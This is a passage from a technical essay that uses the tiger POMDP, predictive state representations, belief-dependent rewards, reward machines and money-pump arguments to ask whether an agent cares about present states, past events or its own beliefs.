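Now suppose that the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 between growls. If the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left is $p$, then just before the next growl it is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

The growl then multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 in favor of the side it came from, as before. The two histories no longer lead to the same belief:

| Growls | Belief after the first | After the second | After the third |
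|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, left | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Right, left, left | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Older growls now count for less because the tiger may have moved since. The sequence right-left-left is stronger evidence that the tiger is on the left than left-right-left is, because its one growl from the right is the oldest.

The agent that waits for two growls in a row listens at 0.80 and opens at 0.89, as we would expect from an agent that waits until it is sure enough. It makes exactly the same choices as an agent that opens a door as soon as one side's probability exceeds a threshold between 0.85 and 0.89. Of all the histories after which it listens, a single growl makes it most confident about either side, with a probability of 0.85. Of all the histories after which it opens a door, one growl from one side followed by two from the other makes it least confident, with a probability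 of 0.89.

An ordinary reward table can make this rule strictly best. Suppose the agent gets 10 for opening the safe door, −10 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. At a belief of 0.85, the agent should listen, because the expected total is about 7.3 for listening and 7.0 for opening. At 0.89, it should open, because opening gives about 7.8 and listening about 7.4. If the tiger stays put, waiting for a lead of two is better under the same rewards, with an expected total of 6.71 compared with 6.61 for the two-in-a-row rule.

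The behavior and the rewards are the same in both cases. Only the tiger has changed, but that changes whether a preference over states can fully explain what the agent does. So even if we know an agent's full policy, meaning what it would do after every history, we can't classify the agent without a model of the world.

To learn about an agent's preferences, we have to apply the test to the beliefs that the agent itself would form. For example, an agent might mistakenly think that a stationary tiger moves. It would then follow the two-in-a-row rule because it cares where the tiger is now. If we computed its beliefs from the true model, we would find that it acts differently after histories that lead to the same belief, and we might wrongly conclude that it cares about the order of the growls.

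### When the test excludes nothing

The eight possible sequences of three growls lead to only four beliefs if the tiger stays put, but to eight if it moves. When it moves, every rule for what to do after the third growl is a function of belief, including an absurd one that opens a door after left-right-left but keeps listening after three growls from the left, so passing the test means nothing. This is the belief version of Byrnes's point about trees, where paths never rejoin. The two-in-a-row rule looked like a response to evidence because one threshold reproduced it, but no single threshold reproduces the absurd rule.

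Problems like this may be common. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) study hidden Markov chains, which are like POMDPs in which the agent observes but does not act. They note that an observer of even a small chain generally passes through infinitely many beliefs. In one of their examples, with two hidden states and two symbols, the beliefs form a Cantor set, the set of points that remains if we keep removing the middle of every interval. The two symbols move the belief into separate parts of the set, so an exact belief determines every symbol seen so far.

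Whether the test is empty depends on how often histories of the same length produce the same belief, so the test can still be informative when there are infinitely many beliefs. When the tiger stays put, there are also infinitely many beliefs, one for each possible lead, but most histories still share their belief with others.

A small change to the model can also make histories that led to the same belief lead to slightly different ones. If the tiger moves with probability 0.001, left-right-left leads to a belief of about 0.8493 and right-left-left to about 0.8507, so the two-in-a-row rule technically passes the test for these histories. But the value of an action changes only slightly when the belief does. With the original rewards, opening the right door is worth only about 0.15 more at the higher belief. An agent can open at one of these beliefs and listen at the other without losing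 reward only if the two actions are almost equally good at both. We should therefore also compare histories that lead to nearly the same belief, and ask how much the agent's choice would have to affect its reward to justify acting differently.

A modeler can also make a policy pass the test by adding past growls to the hidden state, as with "which growl came first" earlier. If the state includes every growl, no two histories lead to the same belief, so every policy passes.

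Finally, we might choose the model to fit the behavior. Someone who watches the agent follow the two-in-a-row rule could decide that it must think the tiger moves 10% of the time, simply because that assumption makes the rule a function of belief. The test then rules out much less, because we have adjusted the beliefs until the agent passes.

This last problem has a fairly good remedy, unlike the choice of what to include in the state. If the tiger stays put, two growls ten steps apart come from the same side 74.5% of the time. If it moves with probability 0.1 at each step, they match only about 53% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons should be enough to tell which model is right. To find out which model the agent has, we could offer it bets on the same question. An agent that thinks the tiger moves should pay at most 53 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the growls match, and one that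 thinks it stays put should pay up to 74. This lets us work out the agent's beliefs before we look at which doors it opens.

### Letting predictions define the state

Without a principle for what belongs in the state, a modeler could add the whole history to it. One proposal is to define the state by what it predicts about observations. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh describe a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as listening twice and hearing two growls from the left. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. If the predictions for a set of tests determine the predictions for all other tests, they can serve as the state.

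In the tiger problem, the prediction for the next growl determines every other prediction. If the probability of hearing it from the left is 0.745, the tiger must be on the left with probability 0.85, and the other predictions follow from that. Littman and colleagues give an example that needs two predictions. A system has five positions in a row. One action, "float," moves it one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would run off the end. The other, "reset," sends it to the rightmost position and produces a signal only if it is already there. After a reset, the probability that another reset would produce a signal is 1. It falls to 0.5 after one float, is still 0.5 after two, and falls to 0.375 after three. The prediction for an immediate reset is therefore the same after one float as after two, but the prediction for one more float followed by a reset is 0.5 in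 the first case and 0.375 in the second. These two predictions always determine all the others, which no fixed number of recent observations can do.

Littman and colleagues prove that we never need more tests than there are hidden states in the smallest POMDP that describes the system. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive this from a table with a row for each history and a column for each test. If $U$ is the matrix of each test's probability from each hidden state, the row for history $h$ is

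$$b_h^\top U.$$

Two histories with the same belief therefore have the same row. *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023) makes the same point about hidden Markov models, where histories with equal beliefs give the same distribution over futures.

The converse is false. If a modeler adds "which growl came first" to the hidden state, the histories left-right-left and right-left-left lead to different beliefs, but their rows stay identical. Defining states by predictions is useful here because it keeps the two histories in the same state, even if the modeler adds more facts that don't affect predictions.

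Processes without actions have a unique smallest set of predictive states. Jurgens and Crutchfield call these causal states, and each one groups together the pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. According to *Topology, Convergence, and Reconstruction of Predictive States* (2021), under suitable conditions each belief that an observer settles into over time maps to one causal state, and every causal state has at least one such belief and can have several.

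The definition also applies to agents that have to reason about each other. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) works through a tiger problem with two agents, each of which hears its own growls. What an agent hears is evidence about both the tiger's position and what the other agent has heard. The order of the growls still carries no information, because an agent that heard left then right assigns the same probabilities to the tiger's position and to the other agent's growls as one that heard right then left.

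Predictive states also classify the coffee robot's preference sensibly. Suppose a person who asked for coffee and didn't get it will complain. The request then affects what the robot can expect to hear, so "someone is waiting for coffee" is part of the predictive state, and the robot's preference can be state-based. If the request leaves no trace that the robot could ever observe, histories with and without it give the same predictions. A robot that still acts differently after these histories cares about a past event that has no further effects it could detect, which is close to what we ordinarily mean by caring about the past for its own sake.

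For this to work, we can't count the robot's reward as an observation. Otherwise the request would always predict the reward for delivering coffee, and the preference we were trying to classify would help define the states. Littman and colleagues leave reward out of their definition, though only because they are interested in prediction and not control.

Predictive states can leave out a hidden fact that an agent cares about but will never observe. For example, someone may want a distant friend to be happy but never hear from them again. Two histories can then imply different things about the friend but give the same predictions for later observations. Predictive states merge these histories, so the concern would count as history-based even though it is about the present state of the world. We can avoid this by including the friend's happiness in the model, but then we again rely on the modeler's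 judgment.

### Limits on what the observer can do

Nixon adds a limit on memory. Two histories count as equivalent if no controller from a chosen family could distinguish them by acting and observing the results. The family might contain all controllers with at most two memory states. Nixon proves that, for any chosen family, merging equivalent histories gives a unique smallest model that preserves everything these controllers could observe.

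This removes the modeler's freedom to add idle facts, but the result depends on which controllers we include. Nixon compares two families of controllers in the tiger problem. Every controller has one memory state, but those in one family can also use a clock. With four steps, there are 31 possible observation histories, counting the empty one. Controllers without a clock divide them into 11 classes, and those with a clock divide them into 16. With ten steps, there are 2,047 histories, which fall into 56 classes without a clock and 1,024 with one.

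Counting beliefs gives exactly the smaller numbers. There is one possible belief before any growl, two after one growl, three after two and four after three, which makes ten. All the histories of length four form one more class, because the episode is over and nothing is left to predict, so the total is 11. The same count gives 56 for ten steps.

The clock probably makes a difference because Nixon's histories record observations but not actions. A controller without a clock or memory must always do the same thing, such as listen. One with a clock could open a door first and then listen. In the original tiger problem, opening a door moves the tiger to a random side, so what the agent heard at that moment is no evidence of where the tiger is now. Left-right and right-left then imply different beliefs about the tiger's location. If the histories recorded that the agent had listened both times,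 they would again be equivalent.

Nixon's exact guarantee covers goals that depend only on the agent's observations and actions. For rewards that depend on hidden states, there is an approximate bound, which Nixon describes as vacuous for the tiger problem's usual rewards. This approach therefore shares the limitation of predictive states. It provides a principled way to determine which histories an observer could tell apart, but an agent may care about things that no such observer could detect.

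### Matching averages instead of choices

In a weaker sense, we can always replace a history-conditioned policy with a belief-based one. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, considered a system whose state the decision maker can see. They proved that for any rule, even one that uses the whole history, there is a rule based only on the current state and time that gives each state-action pair the same probability at every step as the original rule does. The replacement may have to randomize.

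Their theorem covers systems with finitely many states. A POMDP with finitely many actions and observations can reach only finitely many beliefs by any given step, so the same argument works with beliefs as the states. Given a policy $\pi$, let the replacement choose actions with probability

$$f_t(a \mid b) = \Pr{}_{\pi}(a_t = a \mid b_t = b).$$

We look at all the cases where the original agent has belief $b$ at step $t$ and copy the proportions in which it takes each action.

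The proof is by induction on the time step. Both agents start with the same belief. Suppose that at step $t$ any given belief is equally likely for both agents. By construction, any given combination of belief and action is then also equally likely for both. The probabilities for the next belief depend only on the current belief and action, so they match at step $t+1$ as well.

In this example, the tiger stays put and the agent follows the two-in-a-row rule. When the agent's belief is 0.85 after the third growl, it has heard left-right-left half the time and right-left-left the other half. It listens after the first sequence and opens the right door after the second, so the replacement policy opens the right door with probability 1/2 after either. At a belief of 0.15, the replacement opens the left door with probability 1/2. It uses the same probabilities after any later odd-numbered growl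 that leaves one side ahead by one. Its expected total under the original rewards is about 2.3, the same as the original rule's.

The two policies have the same expected total for every state-based reward table. A belief determines the probability of each hidden state, so the two policies also take each action in each hidden state equally often at every step. Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev (2020) point out in *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* that most of the usual criteria, including discounted totals and long-run averages, depend only on these frequencies. However, the replacement policy generally depends on the starting probabilities, so we may have to compute a new one if those change.

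The equivalence theorem guarantees that some belief-based policy is optimal. Derman and Strauch's theorem shows that a belief-based policy can match the expected reward of any policy, even a bad one. But the existence of a matching policy doesn't reveal a hidden preference over states. If an agent randomizes between listening and opening at a belief of 0.85, its behavior is optimal for a state-based reward only if both actions are equally good at that belief, which is the condition we found for the original rule.

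The action frequencies at each step also don't show how actions at different steps are correlated. Suppose an agent flips a coin and then takes either action A twice or action B twice. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so its total is 2 or 0 with equal probability. The replacement flips a new coin at each step. Its expected total is also 1, but it gets exactly 1 half the time, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. This difference matters to someone who wants to avoid low totals as well as do well on average. This is one reason why *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011), which studies goals that involve both the mean and the variance of the total, considers policies based on an enlarged state as well as those based on the original one.

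The difference is largest for goals about whole histories. Suppose the goal is to open a door at the first moment when two growls in a row have come from the same side. The two-in-a-row rule always succeeds. Its replacement succeeds about 86% of the time, because after the third growl it may open too early or wait too long. The best belief-based policy succeeds about 87% of the time. It can succeed whenever the first two growls match, which happens 74.5% of the time. When they differ, it has to make the same choice after the third growl whether or not the last two match, so it succeeds in at most half of those cases.

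An observer who only counted how often the agent took each action at each belief and step could never distinguish the original policy from the replacement. An observer who recorded complete episodes eventually could, because the original never opens a door after left-right-left, while the replacement does so half the time.

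## Which rewards over beliefs come from preferences over states

When the tiger moves between growls, the eight possible sequences of three growls lead to eight different beliefs, so every rule for choosing the next action from the growls is a function of belief. Most of these rules still can't be strictly best for any preference over states, because the expected value of a state-based reward is linear in the belief.

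Linearity also tells us whether a given reward over beliefs, $\rho(b, a)$, comes from a state-based one. Let $e_s$ be the belief that the state is certainly $s$. A matching reward table would need $R(s, a) = \rho(e_s, a)$, so the rewards for certain beliefs have to determine all the others:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, \rho(e_s, a).$$

If this holds for every belief and action, we have found the table. Otherwise, no table over these states and actions produces the reward.

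### Choices that no reward table explains

Suppose an agent has heard some growls and must finish by pressing one of two buttons, "sure" or "unsure". If the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability $p$, pressing "sure" is worth $|2p - 1|$ and pressing "unsure" is worth 0.5. The agent presses "sure" at a belief of 0.2 or 0.8, where it is worth 0.6, and "unsure" at a belief of 0.5, where "sure" is worth 0.

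No state-based reward makes these choices strictly best. Let $D(p)$ be the expected reward for "sure" minus the expected reward for "unsure". With a state-based reward, $D$ is linear, so

$$D(0.5) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(0.8).$$

If "sure" is strictly better at 0.2 and 0.8, both terms on the right are positive, and "sure" is strictly better at 0.5 too.

The same argument works for any number of actions. In a final choice, an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief between them. So when there are two hidden states, the beliefs at which the rule picks each action must form an unbroken range. Any rule with this property is strictly best for some reward table, because we can give each action an expected-reward line with a greater slope than the one before and make neighboring lines cross where the rule switches.

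If the tiger moves and the agent hears three growls before its final choice, there are $3^8$, or 6,561, possible rules for choosing whether to listen or open one of the doors. All of them are belief-based, but only 171 can be strictly best for a state-based reward. If the tiger stays put and the agent hears ten growls, there are 177,147 belief-based rules, of which only 333 can be strictly best for a state-based reward.

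This excludes many of the absurd rules that passed the equal-belief test. With a moving tiger, growls from the left, right and left again lead to a belief of 0.80, three growls from the left lead to 0.97, and three from the right lead to 0.03. Suppose an agent opens a door after the first sequence and listens after the other two. If listening is best at 0.03 and 0.97, it must also be best at 0.80.

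The choice must be the last one. Suppose the agent can either leave, for a reward of 0, or enter a room where it must open one of the two doors under the original rewards. Entering is worth 4.5 at a belief of 0.05 or 0.95 but −45 at 0.5, so the agent enters at 0.05 and 0.95 and leaves at 0.5. An ordinary reward table can produce this behavior because the agent would open a different door at each of the two beliefs where it enters. An observer who didn't know about the doors might conclude that the agent likes certainty for its own sake.

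### Linearity and the independence axiom

If we hold the action fixed, a belief is a lottery over hidden states. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent whose preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms ranks them by a linear function of the probabilities.

The reward for "sure" violates independence. Certainty that the tiger is on the left is worth 1, as is certainty that it is on the right. Since these two lotteries are equally good, independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed, half and half, with certainty that the tiger is on the left. But the first mixture still has the tiger on the left for certain and is worth 1, while the second has even odds and is worth 0.

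But if we count the agent's beliefs as the outcomes, it obeys all four axioms, including independence, because it maximizes the expected value of $\rho$ over lotteries on beliefs. It prefers a coin flip that will leave it certain which side the tiger is on to staying at even odds, although the tiger is equally likely to be on either side in both cases.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the axioms to sequential choice, using preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. With some further assumptions, including consistency before and after the agent picks an action, the value of an action is a reward plus some multiple of the average value of the next state. The multiple can vary with the state and action, and can exceed one. Because the values of the possible next states are only averaged, this formula can't include an extra reward for knowing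 which of them has occurred.

### Rewards for knowing

Some engineering problems do call for such a reward. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the ρ-POMDP, which keeps the states, actions and observations of a POMDP but lets the reward be any function $\rho(b, a)$ of belief and action. One of its examples is locating a hidden object. The agent can succeed without seeing the object if it searches every place but one, so a reward for seeing the object would miss some successes.

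A common choice of $\rho$ uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s) \log_2 b(s).$$

In the tiger problem, the entropy $H(b)$ is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the agent is certain. A reward of $1 - H(b)$ is therefore highest when the agent is certain, whichever door it thinks the tiger is behind. This reward is convex in the belief, and Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex, so is the optimal value. As in an ordinary POMDP, the agent never loses by receiving free information.

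They also consider the objection that information is always a means, so a properly specified problem needs only ordinary rewards. They answer that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. A surveillance system, for example, may have to watch an area before anyone knows what it will find or how to respond. This is a good reason to give a machine a reward for information, but the designer may still want the information only for later decisions.

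We can often rewrite a reward for certainty as a state-based reward by adding actions. For example, we can replace the "sure" button with "sure it's on the left" and "sure it's on the right", each worth 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The better of these has an expected reward of exactly $|2p - 1|$. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) describes a general version of this result, in which a problem with a convex and piecewise linear $\rho$ is equivalent to one in POMDP-IR, a framework with linear rewards. Entropy is not piecewise linear, but if the agent can report any probability $q$ and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true side, its best expected reward is $-H(b)$.

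So an agent that seems to value certainty may be making guesses that the observer can't see. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that some MDPs over beliefs have an optimal policy that isn't optimal for any POMDP. The agent with two buttons is an example if we keep its states and actions fixed, but not if we also let it guess.

Guesses can't explain every reward over beliefs, because the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an agent in a museum that earns a reward when it is sufficiently sure where a visitor is. Suppose it earns 1 if its highest probability for any location is above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 0.95, the agent earns 1. A free clue might make it certain with probability 3/4 and lower its confidence to 0.8 with probability 1/4, which would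 reduce its expected reward to 0.75. The agent would therefore refuse the clue, which an agent with state-based preferences has no reason to do.

Other rewards favor uncertainty, as in covert and privacy-preserving control, which Molloy (2026) mentions in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*. Such rewards are usually concave, so planners can't rely on convexity. Molloy instead shows that if the reward changes at a limited rate as the belief changes, so does the optimal value, for any discount factor below 1. Earlier results for problems without a deadline required a discount factor below 0.5. Planners can therefore approximate the value with a known error. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the computation these rewards require when positions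 are continuous, as when a robot works out where it is. Its planner updates entropy estimates as it adds samples, instead of recalculating them each time.

### Listening without doors

We can test whether an agent values knowledge for its own sake by removing the doors from the tiger problem. The agent can then either listen, with a reward of −1, or do nothing, with a reward of 0. Because nothing it hears can improve a later decision, an agent with the original rewards will do nothing, whatever its belief.

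Now suppose the agent also earns $v$ for each bit by which its entropy falls. The first growl takes its belief from 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.61. This is worth $0.39v$, so the agent listens if $v$ is above about 2.6. On average, a second growl lowers the entropy by only another 0.21 bits, so an agent with $v = 3$ listens only once.

If the agent instead earns a reward at every step for how certain it is, it keeps benefiting from a growl until the episode ends. With ten rewarded steps after the growl, a reward of about 0.26 per bit per step is enough to make it listen. We should therefore vary the penalty for listening and the episode length before concluding that an agent doesn't value certainty.

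An agent that pays to listen might simply enjoy listening, which is a state-based preference. We can test this by starting the agent at even odds about the tiger's position and replacing the growls with random ones that carry no information. If its reward depends only on the tiger's position and the act of listening, it would pay as much for random growls as for informative ones. The agent must also believe that the doors are gone for good. If it thinks they might come back, it could pay to listen because the information would help it choose a door later.

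We can apply the test to active inference, a theory of perception and action that comes from neuroscience. Its agents minimize a quantity called expected free energy, which combines how well they expect their observations to match their preferences with how much they expect to learn. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, consider problems in which the agent makes observations and then commits to an action, without disturbing the hidden state beforehand. They prove that minimizing expected free energy is then the same as solving a ρ-POMDP that adds one unit of reward for each nat of expected information gain. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

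The first growl provides about 0.27 nats of information, so without doors this agent would not accept a penalty of 1 to hear it. But if we divide every reward in the tiger problem by ten, the penalty falls to 0.1 and the agent listens. The same division makes no difference to an agent with state-based preferences, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Cooper and Velasquez present the weight of 1 as one that designers no longer have to tune. But they use the reward table directly, so designers still determine how curious the agent is by choosing the table's units.

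In their experiments, planners using this weight matched or beat planners that looked equally far ahead but counted only ordinary rewards. The weight also made the agent explore too much in a test where the penalty for a wrong choice was no larger than the reward for a right one. Wei explains why a bonus for information can help even if the designer cares only about ordinary rewards. A planner that assumes it will never update its beliefs doesn't account for how observations could help it later, and the bonus partly makes up for this. The agent then values information in itself because its designer wanted information for other purposes, and it may keep collecting it when those purposes no longer apply.

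Rewarding an agent for learning can also differ from rewarding it for knowing. If the tiger stays put, the information gains add up to the total fall in entropy, so the two rewards are equivalent. But suppose the agent can press a button, without penalty, that moves the tiger to a random side. An agent that values certainty has no reason to press it. An agent rewarded for learning gains 0.27 from the first growl after each press and loses 0.1 for listening, so it can press and listen repeatedly for a net reward of 0.17 each time.

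Economists have studied a similar preference about when people learn outcomes. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, axiomatized the choices of someone who cares when a lottery's uncertainty resolves. In general, no single utility function over the payoffs can represent these choices, because the payoffs and their probabilities can be the same whether the person finds out today or tomorrow. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask how much you would pay to learn your lifetime consumption now if it were already fixed but unknown to you.

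The tiger problem without doors doesn't test for this preference, because the agent's payoff doesn't depend on where the tiger is. We can fix this by promising the agent 10 tomorrow if the tiger is on the left and nothing otherwise. The agent still can't use what it hears. If it will pay to listen today, but wouldn't pay without the promise, it cares about when it learns its own payoff. An agent that is curious about where the tiger is would pay in both cases.

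### Wanting to have played the whole song

The musician in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* wants to have played the whole song, not just to believe they have. We can describe this goal without a reward over beliefs by adding another hidden fact to the state, namely whether the musician has played the whole song.

The state can include a flag that is true if the musician has skipped no passage since they last started the piece. The musician may not know whether the flag is true, so they have a belief about it, as they do about the rest of the state. Suppose playing the last note is worth 10 if the flag is true and nothing if it is false. If the musician thinks it is true with probability $f$, the expected reward is $10f$, which is linear in the belief. The goal is now state-based, so the belief MDP works as usual.

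Say the musician can instead carefully replay the whole song, which reduces their reward from 10 to 8. They should finish if $f$ is above 0.8 and start again if it is below. At 0.7, they would give up as much as 1.4 of reward to ask a sound engineer whether they had skipped anything, because the answer would raise their expected reward from 8 to 9.4. After the concert, when they can no longer start again, they would give up nothing to find out. A real musician might still want to know, which would show that they also care about what they believe.

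The reward $10f$ is also ten times the musician's confidence that they have played everything. So a musician who only wanted to be confident, and valued confidence in proportion to its level, would make all the same choices. The doorless test would miss this preference too, because evidence may raise or lower the musician's confidence but doesn't change it on average, so they wouldn't give up anything to get it.

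To distinguish these musicians, we need something that changes their confidence without providing evidence, such as a pill that gives them a vivid false memory of a complete performance. The musician who wants to have played the song should refuse the pill because it doesn't change the flag, but the one who wants to feel confident may take it. The belief MDP can't represent this pill, because its beliefs change only by correct updating. To include it, a modeler would have to represent the musician's memory separately, as a part of the world that can be wrong.

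### When a small record is enough

The song needs only one extra bit, although the flag may double the number of hidden states. Goals that cover a long time don't necessarily need more memory. For the author who wants a reader every year for a thousand years, a calendar and two flags are enough. One flag records whether every completed year had a reader, and the other records whether anyone has read the book this year. But a musician who wants to play ten songs in any order needs a flag for each song, which makes 1,024 combinations.

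Researchers in reinforcement learning often write such records as reward machines. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, changes state when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its state and the latest event. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), its role is to store enough history to make the reward Markovian again.

*Reward Machines* (2020) explains which goals this works for. The history can affect the reward only through which of finitely many patterns it matches, and each pattern must be a regular expression, which a device with fixed memory can recognize. "Coffee, then the office" is such a pattern. A reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place doesn't qualify if the count can grow without limit. With a deadline, the count has a maximum, so a finite record is always possible, but it may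 be large.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the machine must distinguish a very large number of histories. An agent must find treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the same route. With four directions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves, and the machine must record which one the agent took. It stores the moves in a stack, with the latest on top. On the way back, the agent can choose each move by looking only at the top entry, so its policy can be simple even though the full record is not.

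Some goals may have no finite record. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* groups histories into states much as Haskell does, and there may be uncountably many groups even if the original problem has finitely many states.

Like the musician, the agent may also be unsure which events have occurred. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) proves that a task with a reward machine and uncertain events is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with the state of the machine. In the paper's example, a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Whether it has gold is a hidden flag, much like the musician's.

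The robot has to update its belief about the flag correctly. It might think that a cell contains gold with probability 0.6, and dig there three times. If it treats each dig as an independent chance, it will conclude that it has gold with probability $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 0.94. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the probability is still 0.6. Li and colleagues warn that mistakes like this can lead to dangerous behavior, so an agent with the right goal may still act badly.

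A small, explicit record can also help an agent learn. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns the reward machine from unreliable reports of events and keeps a belief about the machine's current state. The system did about as well as those that used handwritten machines, and better than recurrent networks that had to learn what to remember. This result doesn't show whether an agent trained without such a record cares about past events.

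### Three agents that use memory

An agent may use its memory because it cares about the present state, past events, or its own beliefs. If the agent chooses well by its own standards and we know what it believes, the tests in this table help us tell which of these it cares about. The middle test compares histories that lead to the same belief about the present, excluding any flags that only record the past.

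| What the agent cares about | Pays to listen without doors? | Acts differently after equal-belief histories? | Takes a pill for false confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present state | No | Only if its options tie | No |
| Past events | No | Yes, if the difference matters to its goal | No |
| Its own beliefs | Yes, if it values certainty | Only if its options tie | Yes, unless it values only accurate beliefs |

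The tiger agent, the musician and the agent with the "sure" button all need to remember what they have observed. We can make the musician's goal state-based by adding a flag to the state. We could do the same for the agent with the button by adding its belief to the state, but the state would then describe the agent's mind as well as the tiger. Araya-López and colleagues similarly considered putting the whole history in the state, but rejected the idea because the number of states would grow too large.

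An agent can have several of these concerns at once. A musician might want to have played the whole song, to know that they did, and to get home before the last train. If they pay the engineer after the concert, we learn that they value knowing, but not how much of their care during the performance came from wanting to know and how much from wanting to play every note. To separate those two motives, we would have to watch what they do when they can replay a missed passage but will never find out whether they missed it.

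## Money pumps against agents with memory and uncertainty

If the tiger agent hears a growl from the left and then one from the right, it has lost 2 units of reward and is back at even odds. The job candidate who paid the dean $60 to get contract A back also ended up where they started, but that loss was certain from the outset, whereas the agent made a sensible choice to listen that happened to turn out badly.

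### Paying for information

Suppose the agent has three actions and can use any of them to leave, for a reward of 0. Its best plan is to listen twice, open the opposite door if the growls agree, and leave if they don't. The growls disagree 25.5% of the time, and the agent then leaves with a total reward of −2. The rest of the time, opening the door has an expected reward of 6.7. The plan's expected total reward is therefore 0.745 × 6.7 − 2, or about 3.0, so listening is better than leaving at once, even though both growls are wrong 2.25% of the time and the agent then loses 102.

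A money pump must leave the agent with less than it would have had under some other available plan, whatever the hidden state and whatever the agent observes. If the growls come from the tiger's side only half the time, they carry no information, and an agent that buys ten of them and leaves has lost 10 after each of the 1,024 possible sequences. Gustafsson applies the same standard to agents that violate the independence axiom. The pump against them involves chance events, but however these turn out, the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free.

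The agent must also know about all the offers in advance. If it buys random growls because it thinks they are right 85% of the time, it is wrong about the sensor, but its preferences may be fine. Gustafsson excludes such cases because losing money to someone who knows more than you does not necessarily show irrationality.

An agent can be certain to lose money or reward without being exploited. The agent that values certainty gives up reward to listen when there are no doors, and gets the knowledge it wanted. The traveler who already knows which locker has the prize, but makes another round trip to San Jose, loses $100 on every branch. The trip is a waste if they care only about money, the prize and where they end up, but not if they also enjoy the train ride.

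### What memory does to a cycle

The job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose their policy depends only on the contract they hold and the one on offer. Nothing is hidden here, so beliefs add no information. After three swaps with the dean, at $20 each, the candidate faces the first offer again and accepts it again, and after a hundred such rounds they have paid $6,000.

Suppose the candidate remembers every contract they have given up or refused, and never takes a contract they like less than one of these. They swap A for C as before. When the dean offers B, they refuse, because they gave up A and prefer A to B. They keep C, which they prefer to their original contract, A, and have paid $20 once.

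Foresight would also have stopped this pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore put the payment first in the version described in the first section, where the candidate pays to keep A before the dean can offer B and then C. Gustafsson shows that, with enough repetitions, the candidate would pay more than $1,000,000 in advance. The memory rule defeats this version too. By the last choice the candidate has refused B, so they would keep A rather than take C, which they like less than B. Knowing this, they refuse B at the middle choice and refuse to pay at the start.

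The rule works by overriding one of the preferences in the cycle. The drawback is that the candidate has to turn down C at the last choice even though they prefer it to A. Refusing every trade would protect the candidate from money pumps just as well, but they would never get C when they wanted it.

The candidate with a memory fails the equal-belief test. Someone who started with C and sat out the first round now also holds C and faces the same offers, but takes B when the candidate doesn't.

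### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* proposes this kind of rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic. If you had to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might not prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If the extra dollar doesn't do that, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences violate completeness.

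Suppose you own the egg. Someone offers to swap it for the album and, if you accept, then offers to give you back the egg for the album plus a dollar. You have no preference against either swap. If you choose at random each time, you have a 25% chance of paying a dollar to end up with the egg you already had. This pump is "non-forcing" because your preferences allow you to accept the offers but don't require it.

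Under Thornley's rule, you never choose an option if you strictly prefer one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

Unlike the candidate, an agent with gaps never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its offers and choices. Suppose it turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. With foresight, it would have turned down X only if at least one of these options was not worse than X. If the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X, following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the assumption that at least one option was not.

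An agent that follows this rule can use its history without being exploitable. It may trade the album for the egg minus a dollar if it has always owned the album, but it must refuse if it gave up the egg to get the album, even though it owns the same thing and faces the same future in both cases.

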